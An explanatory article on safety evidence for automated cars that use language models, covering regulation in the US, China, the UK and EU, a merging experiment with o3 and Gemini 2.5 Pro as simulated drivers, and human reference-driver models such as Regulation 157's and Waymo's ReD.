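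In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, with no federal approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline to adopt a global regulation if it gives written reasons. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed chapters include safety cases, testing methods and improvements after deployment, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. NHTSA says it has also asked to renew its crash-reporting requirements for automated vehicles for three years. A hybrid's developer is therefore more likely to have to report a crash to federal regulators than to submit a safety case to them beforehand, although some states, such as California, require permits.

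China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and cars that never need a person to take over within their operating limits. When something goes wrong, the car has to be able to change lane and should aim to stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. A backup that can only brake, like some of the simple safety rules used in hybrid controllers, would not meet this requirement.

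Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. An authorised company becomes responsible for how its car drives, and can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information. A developer that knows its language model sometimes misreads roadworks therefore has good reason to say so in the safety case.

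### Which version was approved?

This evidence applies to only one version of the car. According to a UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn while in use. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and reassess before releasing it as a controlled software update. In the EU, the car must also record which software version was running at each significant event, such as a collision.

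If the language model is used only in training, developers need to freeze the driving policy and record the language model's version, the prompts, its outputs, the reward code and the random seeds. Without these records, engineers who find a dangerous behaviour may be unable to trace its cause, particularly if the supplier has since withdrawn the language model. Later releases of the language model do not affect the finished car.

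The onboard version has more parts to freeze, because its behaviour depends on the language model, the prompt, the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, and any documents or past scenes added to the prompt. Xu and colleagues' system retrieves similar scenes from a memory of past drives. If that memory grows on the road, the car may later respond differently to the same request, even without retraining. The safest course is to treat an addition to the memory as a software update.

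If the language model runs on a supplier's server, a faulty update could reach every car at once, and thousands might make the same mistake. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission's March 2026 amendment already requires manufacturers to make arrangements with the suppliers that help develop or deploy their driving systems, so that safety management extends to those suppliers. A carmaker could use such an arrangement to prevent unannounced changes to the model.

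Regulators have not settled how much checking each update needs. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities approve a company's process for managing AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would let carmakers fix a dangerous fault quickly. But a small change to a language model can alter its answers to requests unrelated to the fault, and even a company with a sound process may not test those requests. For the onboard version, a reasonable minimum would be to rerun every earlier test command and scenario before each release, and to keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse.

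## Human-like on average, unsafe in the tail: a merging experiment

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from simulation, where the automated car shares the road with simulated people. The formula-driven cars in highway-env never misjudge a gap, so researchers have looked for substitutes that drive more like humans. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) tested two language models in this role, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them on driving data. They did not propose using either model to control a real car.

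The model's purpose affects what counts as a good result. A model of a human driver used to test automated cars should make human mistakes about as often as humans do. If the model is too careful, the car under test rarely faces a tight merge, so its faults stay hidden. If the model crashes too often, a safe car looks dangerous.

### One merge, eleven starts

The human data come from an earlier experiment at Delft University of Technology, which Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) describe in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*. Two people sat at separate screens, each showing the same two roads from above, merging into one. Each person controlled one car with a gas and a brake pedal. They could not steer or talk to each other, and neither had right of way.

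Each car first passes through a 50 m tunnel at a fixed speed. The drivers gain control once both cars are out, about 50 m before the merge point. Both cars start at 10 m/s, or one at 9.6 and the other at 10.4 m/s, according to Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink's *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023). The experimenters also vary the *projected headway*, the distance by which one car would lead at the merge point if neither changed speed. This headway is at most 4 m and the cars are 4.5 m long, so all 11 combinations of speed and headway end in a crash unless a driver acts.

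Nine pairs of volunteers drove each combination ten times, for 990 trials. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. A crash froze the screen for 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial, but this gave them much less reason to drive carefully than the danger of a real crash would.

Mohammad and colleagues gave each car its own copy of the same language model. Once per simulated second, a program sent each copy both cars' speeds, the distance between them, the distance to the merge point, two seconds of history and the model's previous plan. The researchers prompted the model to drive like a human, avoid collisions and keep a conservative distance. The model chose whether to merge first or yield, then returned 20 accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first second of that plan before the next query. Each model drove from all 11 starting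 conditions ten times, for 110 trials.

### Five measures

Suppose two cars travelling at 10 m/s would reach the merge point at the same time. If one driver brakes at 1 m/s² for a second and then holds 9 m/s, that car is 4.5 m behind when the other reaches the merge point, so the bumpers touch. If the other driver also accelerates at 1 m/s² for a second and then holds 11 m/s, the gap between the bumpers is about 3.7 m.

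Mohammad and colleagues used five measures, most of which appear in the example. They recorded which car merged first and the *gap*, the distance between the cars when the first one reaches the merge point. *Speed deviation* is the root mean square difference between a driver's speed and their initial speed, about 0.9 m/s for each driver in the example. A trial counts as a *joint* effort if both drivers' speed deviations are at least 0.5 m/s. They also recorded the share of trials that ended in a collision.

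| | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Mean speed deviation | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Joint effort | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
| Collisions | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |

On the first three rows, Gemini looks fairly similar to a human driver, and its mean gap is within a centimetre of the human one. But its collision rate was nine times as high. Gemini and the human drivers each happened to have 28 collisions, Gemini in 110 trials and the humans in 990.

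o3 never crashed, but it left more than twice the human gap, and both of its drivers nearly always changed speed. As a controller it would be the better choice of the two. As a stand-in for people it would make merging look far too easy. Drivers who crash at the human rate would match its clean record about 4% of the time.

The human gap of 3.85 m isn't a safety target either. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers it in less than 0.4 seconds, and it reflects people who had been told to hold their speed in a game.

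### The faster car should yield

An average also does not show how a driver responds when the situation changes. To measure this, Mohammad and colleagues fitted the same formula to the humans and to each model:

log-odds of merging first = b₀ + b₁ · (projected headway) + b₂ · (speed advantage)

For humans, b₁ is 1.11 per metre and b₂ is −3.30 per m/s. For o3 they are 1.11 and −0.57, and for Gemini 0.50 and +2.12. Leaving out b₀, which only captures a preference for the left or right car, the coefficients give these chances of merging first:

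| Situation | Humans | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m projected lead, equal speeds | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Projected tie, 0.8 m/s faster | 7% | 39% | 84% |

The human figure in the second row reflects the fact that people nearly always let the car in front go first, even when the car behind is faster. If two cars are due to arrive together, the faster one must still be behind. When it leaves the tunnel at 10.4 m/s, the other car is already almost 4 m ahead.

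Gemini did the opposite, and o3's speed coefficient is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both models' prompts included the distance and the speeds. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may be a poor basis for weighing distance and speed together, or that the models' training data may have biased them, but they did not test either explanation.

This could seriously undermine a simulated test. An automated car trained on real traffic would predict that a faster car behind it will yield, but a car driven by Gemini usually would not. The resulting conflict would be poor evidence of how the automated car handles human drivers.

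Mohammad and colleagues also scored each model on five human driving patterns. Two are the responses to headway and speed described above. The other three are a gap that grows with projected headway, a gap that does not depend on relative speed, and a habit of holding one acceleration for a while before changing it. None of the five measures collisions, and both models scored four out of five even though one never crashed and the other crashed in a quarter of its trials.

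Some of those points were easy to get. A model is credited with the pattern "gap does not depend on relative speed" if the analysis finds no significant effect, and small samples rarely produce significant effects. With o3's 109 usable trials, the estimate is so imprecise that a 0.8 m/s speed difference could change the gap by almost a metre in either direction.

A match in direction can also hide a difference in size. Gaps grow with projected headway for both humans and Gemini, but more than twice as fast for Gemini. With equal speeds, the fitted formulas give these gaps:

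| Projected headway | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3.5 m | 2.7 m |
| 4 m | 4.2 m | 4.3 m |

Gemini left about 80 cm less space than people did in a tie, where neither car has an obvious claim to go first. It left more space than people did in the easier starts, so the overall mean does not show the shortfall in ties.

### The missing 28 trials

The larger problem with the mean gap is that it leaves out every collision. Excluding crashes is a natural choice because they have no meaningful gap at the merge point, but it removes 25% of Gemini's trials and only 3% of the human ones. Gemini's mean of 3.84 m therefore covers only its 82 collision-free merges.

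This kind of selection can even make bad driving look better. Suppose a driver completes six merges with gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m, an average of 3.5 m. A worse driver attempts the same merges but crashes in the two tightest. The remaining four gaps average 4.5 m, so the worse driver appears to leave more room.

If the excluded collisions are counted as gaps of zero, the human mean falls from 3.85 to 3.74 m and Gemini's from 3.84 to 2.86 m, so the difference between them grows from 1 cm to 88 cm. Zero is an arbitrary value for a crash, so quartiles are a better measure. If a crash ranks below any gap, Gemini's lower quartile is a crash, while the human lower quartile is an ordinary merge.

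The speed deviation and joint-effort figures appear to have the same flaw. Gemini's 42.7% is 35 out of 82, so it too covers only the trials without a collision. The formula for who merges first also excludes trials with a collision.

Even without crashes, the human mean describes few actual merges. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024), one pair's gaps ranged from 0 to 9 m in repeats of a single start. A program that always left exactly 3.85 m would match the mean perfectly, never crash and resemble nobody. (The same article gives the human mean as 4.5 m, apparently because it calculates the gap differently, so only figures from one analysis should be compared.)

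That article also presents a conventional driver model that comes much closer to the human crash rate. Each simulated driver plans a constant acceleration, predicts where the other car will be, and replans when the estimated collision risk passes its own threshold. The simulated drivers crashed in 29 of 990 trials, against 28 for the humans, and their mean gap was 4.8 m.

It had an advantage over the language models because Siebinga and colleagues fitted its thresholds to these same 18 people and tuned other settings by hand. Its similar crash rate doesn't establish that it crashes for human reasons either. In one start, a simulated driver came to a complete stop in two of ten trials, which no human driver did. Siebinga and colleagues also left collisions out of their main comparisons, calling them "edge cases". That is reasonable for a study of how people usually merge, but the purpose of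 simulation in a safety test is to examine those cases.

### Asking for human-like driving

Mohammad and colleagues removed one part of the prompt at a time to see what each contributed:

| Removed from the prompt | o3 collisions | o3 gap | Gemini collisions | Gemini gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 9.28 m | 25.45% | 3.84 m |
| Request to be human-like | 1.82% | 9.47 m | 14.55% | 4.39 m |
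| Request to avoid collisions | 3.64% | 9.06 m | 30.91% | 3.68 m |
| Request to keep a conservative distance | 0.91% | 9.42 m | 26.36% | 3.63 m |
| Request to reassess regularly | 0.91% | 9.62 m | 27.27% | 3.58 m |
| Recent history | 2.73% | 9.29 m | 38.18% | 4.82 m |
| Previous plan | 2.73% | 10.63 m | 16.36% | 5.14 m |
| Choice to merge first or yield | 0.91% | 9.57 m | 38.18% | 3.72 m |

The second row shows that without the request to be human-like, Gemini's mean gap moved away from the human value, but its collision rate fell by 11 percentage points, closer to the human rate. Gemini may have responded to the request for human-like driving by driving more recklessly.

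The numbers do not firmly support that. According to the text of the paper, each altered prompt had 55 trials, so 14.55% would be 8 collisions, compared with 28 in 110 for the full prompt. The standard error of the difference, if the two true rates are equal, is

√(0.218 × 0.782 × (1/55 + 1/110)) ≈ 0.068

where 0.218 is the collision rate in all 165 trials together. The difference of 0.109 is 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 11% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 points more collisions to 23 points fewer.

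However, some of the published percentages are impossible with 55 trials. o3's collision rate of 0.91% would mean half a collision in 55 trials, but it matches one collision in 110. For Gemini without the human-likeness request, the joint-effort rate of 41.49% is 39 out of 94, which fits 110 trials with 16 collisions. If there were 110 trials, chance would produce the difference about 4% of the time. That would normally count as significant, but Mohammad and colleagues tried seven alterations, and the probability of getting at least one result this extreme by chance in seven tries is roughly one in four. About 210 trials with each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

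o3's large gap has a clearer explanation to rule out. The prompt had asked for a conservative distance, but removing that request left the gap at 9.42 m, so o3's caution did not come from that sentence.

The same change could also have opposite effects on the two models. Without the explicit choice between merging first and yielding, o3 began to respond to relative speed as humans do and scored five out of five on the human patterns, while Gemini lost a point and its collision rate rose to 38%. o3 also scored five out of five without its previous plan, even though its gap was 10.63 m and both drivers changed speed in every trial that counted, which put it further from the humans on both averages. The pattern score, like the averages, can therefore make a model look more human-like than it is.

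Gemini's apparent human-likeness also came partly from the prompt. It stopped holding steady accelerations when the program no longer sent it the previous plan. A developer who changes the model or the prompt therefore needs to repeat the whole comparison with human data.

### Averages, responses and tails

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) had found a similar mismatch in *Beyond RMSE*. They trained three prediction models on recordings of two American highways. The models differed in the average distance between predicted and actual positions, the usual score for such models. All three correctly reproduced the tendency of the car with the head start to merge first, but they had trouble leaving adequate gaps when changing lane, which could not be inferred from the average error.

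Comparing whole distributions is an improvement. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes this method in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated road users. A program simulates each recorded scene repeatedly, then uses the simulated outcomes to calculate how probable the real one was. It does this for speed, time to collision, distance to the nearest object, collisions and several other quantities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers this approach to nuPlan's mostly pass-or-fail checks for measuring human-likeness. A car that always leaves a 9 m gap and one that always leaves a 4 m gap might both pass such a check, even though human drivers vary the gap they leave.

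The benchmark then combines its results into one number, which can again hide unsafe driving. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) warns that a simple mean of two realism scores lets a model excel at one while its collision rate is disastrous. It uses the harmonic mean instead, which for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.18 rather than 0.5. A simpler solution is to report the collision rate separately, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) does alongside the Waymo score.

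A simulation can match the real crash rate but produce the wrong mix of crash types. If most real crashes at a junction are rear-end collisions but most simulated ones are side impacts, the simulation tests the wrong defences. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) therefore compares the mix of simulated crashes with real statistics, using five broad categories and 16 detailed types.

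Estimating how often rare outcomes occur also takes far more trials than estimating averages. A model that imitated the Delft volunteers perfectly would crash about three times in 110 trials, but anything from zero to seven crashes would be unsurprising. Gemini's 28 crashes are far outside that range, but a model that crashed twice as often as people could easily go undetected.

Some experiments cannot measure this tail. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put 22 simulated cars on a 230 m ring road, with a language model setting each car's target speed twice a second. The cars formed stop-and-go waves like those of human drivers in a 2008 experiment. But a safety filter prevented collisions, so the human-like waves do not show how often the language model would have crashed without the filter.

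### Old models on a short track

Both of Mohammad and colleagues' models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse on any of these measures. Repeating the experiment exactly is also becoming impossible. Since 1 December 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 11 December as the shutdown date for older versions of o3. Mohammad and colleagues left for later the obvious check of varying the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, but Google declared that setting obsolete in July 2026.

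The track leaves out steering, lane choice, right of way and perception errors. Both cars also ran the same model with the same prompt, which may have made ties harder to resolve, since two identical drivers are likely to reach the same decision. The human pairs had an advantage because they could learn each other's habits over 110 merges. Gemini might crash less often against a human or a different model.

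The result applies even less directly to a hybrid controller. Gemini set the accelerations itself, with no trained policy or safety filter to catch a bad plan, and it was never penalized for crashing. A policy trained on a language model's advice might avoid these collisions or cause different ones. Its developers would need the same evidence before calling it human-like, but few have collected it, and REvolve, for example, relied on raters' impressions. A reference driver used as a safety benchmark needs the same scrutiny.

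The Delft data are public and a small trained policy takes very little compute to run, so a developer could adapt one to the pedals-only task and run it 1,000 times from each of the 11 starting conditions. If the policy crashed about as often as the volunteers, those 11,000 trials would estimate its collision rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The human rate would be less certain, because 28 crashes in 990 trials estimate it only to within about one percentage point.

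## The human driver as a yardstick for safety

Developers compare automated cars with human drivers to find out whether the cars drive as people do, whether passengers and other road users accept how they drive, and whether they avoid the crashes that a good driver would avoid. A car can meet one of these standards and fail another. A car that follows 15 m behind another at 30 m/s drives as many people do, and its passengers may not mind, but a good driver would leave far more room. A car that brakes whenever a neighbouring car drifts a little might never hit anything, but it would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it.

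Only the question about crashes concerns safety directly, and resembling a human driver is weak evidence that a system avoids them. In the merging experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the average human gap but crashed nine times as often. To judge crash avoidance, engineers need to know what a good driver would have done in the same situation. They usually calculate this with a reference driver model, which simulates a human driver for comparison with the automated one.

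### The assumed driver decides which crashes count

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway. Where no more specific rule applies, its original text, on the legal database Lexploria, requires the car to limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex gives two models of that driver as guidance. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) describe both models in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* and test them on cases where a vehicle cuts in from the next lane.

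The simpler "competent and careful" model simulates a driver who notices a cut-in once the other vehicle has moved more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total delay of 1.15 seconds. The simulated driver cannot steer, and brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is under 2 seconds. Braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.6 m/s².

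Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s and a van cuts in ahead at a steady 15 m/s, so the closing speed is 10 m/s. The smallest starting gap from which the driver can avoid a crash is roughly

gap = closing speed × (delay + half the build-up time) + closing speed² / (2 × braking)

For the regulation's driver, that is 10 × (1.15 + 0.3) + 100/15.2 ≈ 21 m. If the van is only 18 m ahead when the delay begins, this driver hits it at about 7 m/s. Other assumptions lead to other verdicts:

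| Assumed driver | Delay | Braking | Gap needed | Crash from 18 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's careful driver | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 21 m | Unavoidable |
| Same driver, braking less hard | 1.15 s | 6.0 m/s² | 23 m | Unavoidable |
| Half a second quicker | 0.65 s | 7.6 m/s² | 16 m | Avoidable |
| A fast automated car | 0.25 s | 7.6 m/s² | 12 m | Avoidable |

Under the regulation, an automated car that hits this van has not failed, even if its own sensors and brakes could have prevented the crash. If the regulation assumed a human driver who reacted half a second faster, the crash would count as a failure.

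That half-second is realistic. Olleja and colleagues ran the models on 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary American cars. The "competent and careful" model braked in 34 of them, later than the real driver in 27, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds. It crashed in three events in which the real driver had not. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, and the model's delay before braking is the same however urgent the situation is. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and the other vehicle 1.8 m, a vehicle drifting across at 0.5 m/s takes about a second to move from the model's trigger point to the lane line, while one drifting at 1.5 m/s takes a third of a second.

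The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts both vehicles' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s². It never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. It once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues call the model overly careful and warn that it could classify a crash as preventable because it had already slowed for another vehicle's harmless wobble, which a competent driver would ignore.

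The real drivers avoided every crash partly because the sample contains only near-crashes. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average drivers than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should brake somewhat earlier than they did, so some of the Fuzzy Safety Model's earlier braking may be appropriate, but the other model's late braking is much harder to defend.

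### Waymo's simulated driver

In June, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) introduced a yardstick called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. Its predecessor, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), models when an attentive driver would react to a threat. ReD also models what that driver would do next.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the company's driving system with NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, using simulations of 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal collisions. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's system reduced it by 93%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's system. Waymo's system also did better in every simulated event, which is stronger evidence than a better average. However, the comparison is not independent, because Waymo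 developed both the driving system and NIEON.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how ReD works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep surprise low. In the model, it becomes a cycle:

1. **Perceive.** ReD receives the angle that the other vehicle fills in the driver's view, and the rate at which that angle grows. For a vehicle of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the growth rate is about w·v/d², so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. ReD cannot detect growth below a threshold.
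2. **Predict.** It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, ReD stops assuming that it will behave.
3. **Accumulate surprise.** ReD keeps its current plan while adding up how badly that plan now fits what the driver wants. A new plan has to wait until the total reaches a threshold.
4. **Replan.** It samples a limited number of plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating, and picks the best. The score penalises collisions, high impact speeds, thin safety margins, leaving the lane, losing speed and harsh control. Moving a foot between pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

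The preprint by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) breaks down the response time for a case in which two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front one brakes hard. In ReD, perceiving the braking takes 0.6 seconds, accumulating enough surprise takes another 0.6 and moving the foot takes 0.2, for a response time of 1.4 seconds. Unlike the delay in Regulation 157's simpler model, this response time depends on the situation. It is about a second when the gap is short and longer when the gap is long, as it is for people.

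### What ReD has to match

Schumann and colleagues tuned ReD by hand on two kinds of conflict. In 896 simulations of a car braking ahead, ReD's response times and braking were close to the trends in earlier human studies. For an oncoming car that swerves into the driver's lane, they used a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds with 21 or 22 human responses per version. Most people steered towards the opposite lane when the swerve was steep and towards the shoulder when it was shallow. At an angle in between, most people crashed. ReD behaved similarly and crashed in about 82% of its runs at the middle angle.

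The best evidence comes from a third conflict that was not used for tuning, in which a car on a side road turns right into the driver's lane without yielding. ReD mostly avoided the crash when the other car started from rest and often crashed when it rolled through without stopping, as did the 26 Canadian volunteers. ReD's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

ReD matches human drivers partly because it has the same weaknesses. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut its crashes at the middle angle from 82% to 52%. Removing the slow build-up of surprise prevented every crash with the car that rolled through, and removing the expectation that others obey the rules prevented nearly all of them. But reacting faster isn't always safer. In the shallow swerve, ReD without the build-up of surprise braked to a halt and could no longer steer out of the way.

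Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" driver. The published comparisons only support calling it a typical attentive driver, because the human data came from volunteers and ordinary traffic, and no one tested how carefully those people normally drove. ReD leaves out distraction, so it is better than the average driver on the road, but a careful driver might also have slowed down sooner.

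ReD's results also need a rule for interpreting them, because its choices vary between runs, whereas Regulation 157's models give one answer per situation. If ReD avoids a crash in 18% of runs, someone has to decide whether that crash counts as avoidable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hybrid controller crashes in 40 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins and the reference driver in 95. The controller crashes less often overall. But if five of its 40 crashes happened where the reference driver reliably avoided crashing, it still fails the test that Olleja and colleagues propose, in which an automated car should never crash where a competent and careful driver model does not.

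ReD supports this kind of case-by-case comparison in a conflict with one other vehicle. It does not give a crash rate per mile because it does not measure how often such conflicts occur. The simulated vehicles also do not react to ReD, and the model does not include rain, fog or glare. In the paper, the researchers wrote the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario, although Waymo describes ReD as fully automated and potentially suitable for thousands of scenarios. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how much these choices matter.

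### "Careful and competent" in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law already holds human drivers to the careful and competent standard. The government's draft principles, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), set the standard at "equivalent" safety, not higher.

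The government stresses that this standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. If such people drove 10% of all miles and crashed five times as often per mile as everyone else, a car that matched the average would crash 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times as often as a sober, attentive driver.

The draft lists behaviours, such as responding to hazards proactively and moving predictably, and contains no crash target, reaction time or braking force. The government argues that early fleets will be too small to prove that a numerical target has been met, and that crash statistics arrive too late to inform a decision about authorisation. Any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, based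 on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

A standard based on behaviours suits situations that nobody has modelled, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgment. Two assessors could disagree about the van that cut in 18 m ahead, whereas Regulation 157's formula gives a single answer, though it may be a poor one. In government workshops, members of the public moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but often found the phrase ambiguous. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

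### A language model as judge

Judging behaviour takes expert time, so a language model is an attractive substitute. *Toward the intelligence evaluation of high-level autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Tongji University, 2026) used a language model to evaluate automated cars in a set of real drives. The researchers then trained a smaller neural network to predict those evaluations from measurements in five dimensions, and applied it to results from the OnSite Autonomous Driving Challenge.

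The abstract doesn't name the five dimensions, so it is unclear how much weight the method gives to avoiding crashes compared with, say, comfort or progress. It reports a pass rate of 86.75% in a "Turing test", which normally tests whether people can tell a machine from a human. Here the test appears to apply to the language model's evaluations, not to the cars' driving, so an evaluation of a car that drove badly could still pass if it read like an expert's criticism.

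The 86.75% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If judges had to pick the human evaluation from a pair and could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine's about half the time. If they labelled evaluations one by one, the figure would mean little without the share of human evaluations that passed as human.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their method agrees closely with human experts and outperforms traditional methods, but the abstract gives no figures for either claim. A judge can agree with experts on most drives and still miss the dangerous ones. If experts found a dangerous mistake in 10 of 1,000 drives, a judge that approved every drive would agree with them 99% of the time. The agreement rate on those ten drives would be more informative than the overall rate.

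If a hybrid controller's reward is written by one language model and its driving is graded by the same model or a closely related one, both may miss the same hazard. A language-model judge could help sort thousands of drives for human review or study whether people would find a car's behaviour acceptable, but evidence that the car avoids crashes has to come from crash data.

### Fourteen crashes in 262 events

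K-Risk, a collection of 31,398 risky events from 20 sets of recorded traffic, appears to offer that kind of evidence for a language-model driver. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*, gave an agent descriptions of 262 extreme events and had it choose one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lane. A simulator then determined whether the action led to a crash. They repeated the test twice after giving the agent feedback on its failures:

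| Driver | Crashes in 262 events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 14 | 5.34% |
| Agent, trial 1 | 12 | 4.58% |
| Agent, trial 2 | 7 | 2.67% |
| Agent, trial 3 | 5 | 1.91% |

The "5% human-driver reference" in one of the paper's charts is therefore 14 recorded crashes divided by the number of events that the researchers selected. It is not a crash rate for human driving in general. If they had added another 262 near misses, the human rate would have halved without any change in how people drove.

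The selection also affects the comparison event by event. The agent could only match or improve on the human outcome in the 14 events where a person crashed, and could only match or worsen it in the other 248. Because only totals are available, the agent's 12 crashes might all be among those 14 events, or it might have avoided a crash in all 14 and crashed in 12 events where people had not. The crash rate would be the same in both cases, but the second would be alarming in a safety case.

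Only trial 1 allows a fair comparison, because in later trials the agent repeated the same events after receiving feedback on its mistakes. The gap between 12 and 14 crashes is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so 262 events are too few to show a difference. Confirming a true difference that small would take roughly 13,000 events for each driver. The gap between trial 3 and the human drivers is 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 6.6. Even if the agent had received no feedback, this would be borderline evidence of a real difference.

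The human drivers and the agent also faced different tasks. The drivers had to notice the danger and steer a real vehicle, while the agent received a written description with warnings about abnormal behaviour. K-Risk is more useful as a source of difficult test scenes than as proof that the agent drives more safely than people.

### Whether a car should drive like a person

The main argument for human-like driving is that other people have to anticipate what the car will do. ReD reacted more slowly to the car that failed to yield because it predicted that others would follow the rules, and human drivers are probably delayed in the same way. An automated car that stops for no visible reason, or pulls out when others expect it to wait, causes this delay in the people around it. The British draft makes predictability a principle for this reason, and one respondent to an earlier call for evidence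 warned that an overcautious car could provoke aggressive driving.

The argument against using human drivers as a yardstick for safety is that people speed, tailgate and look at their phones, and a policy trained to resemble them can learn to drive the same way. Removing lawbreakers from the data would help, but lawful drivers still misjudge gaps. Adding a human reaction delay to a car that can react faster would make it more human-like for no benefit.

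A controller can drive like a human without copying human drivers. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, built a controller that keeps the driver's perceived risk below a threshold. Its behaviour agreed with published descriptions of human driving in seven situations, including curves, overtaking and oncoming traffic. A developer could presumably lower the threshold to make the controller more careful while keeping its driving style human-like.

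It therefore makes sense for an automated car to drive like a person in the ways that help others predict it, such as signalling, lane position and when it gives way, and to set its speed, gaps and reactions by safety. It still has to allow for human limits. Suppose an automated car with a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds follows 10 m behind another at 25 m/s, and the car in front brakes to a stop at 7.6 m/s². The automated car can just stop in time by braking at about 7 m/s². A person driving 25 m behind it who takes 1.4 seconds to respond will hit it, even when braking at 7.6 m/s². If the automated car had left a 25 m gap in front, it could have braked at 5.2 m/s², and the person behind would have been able to stop.
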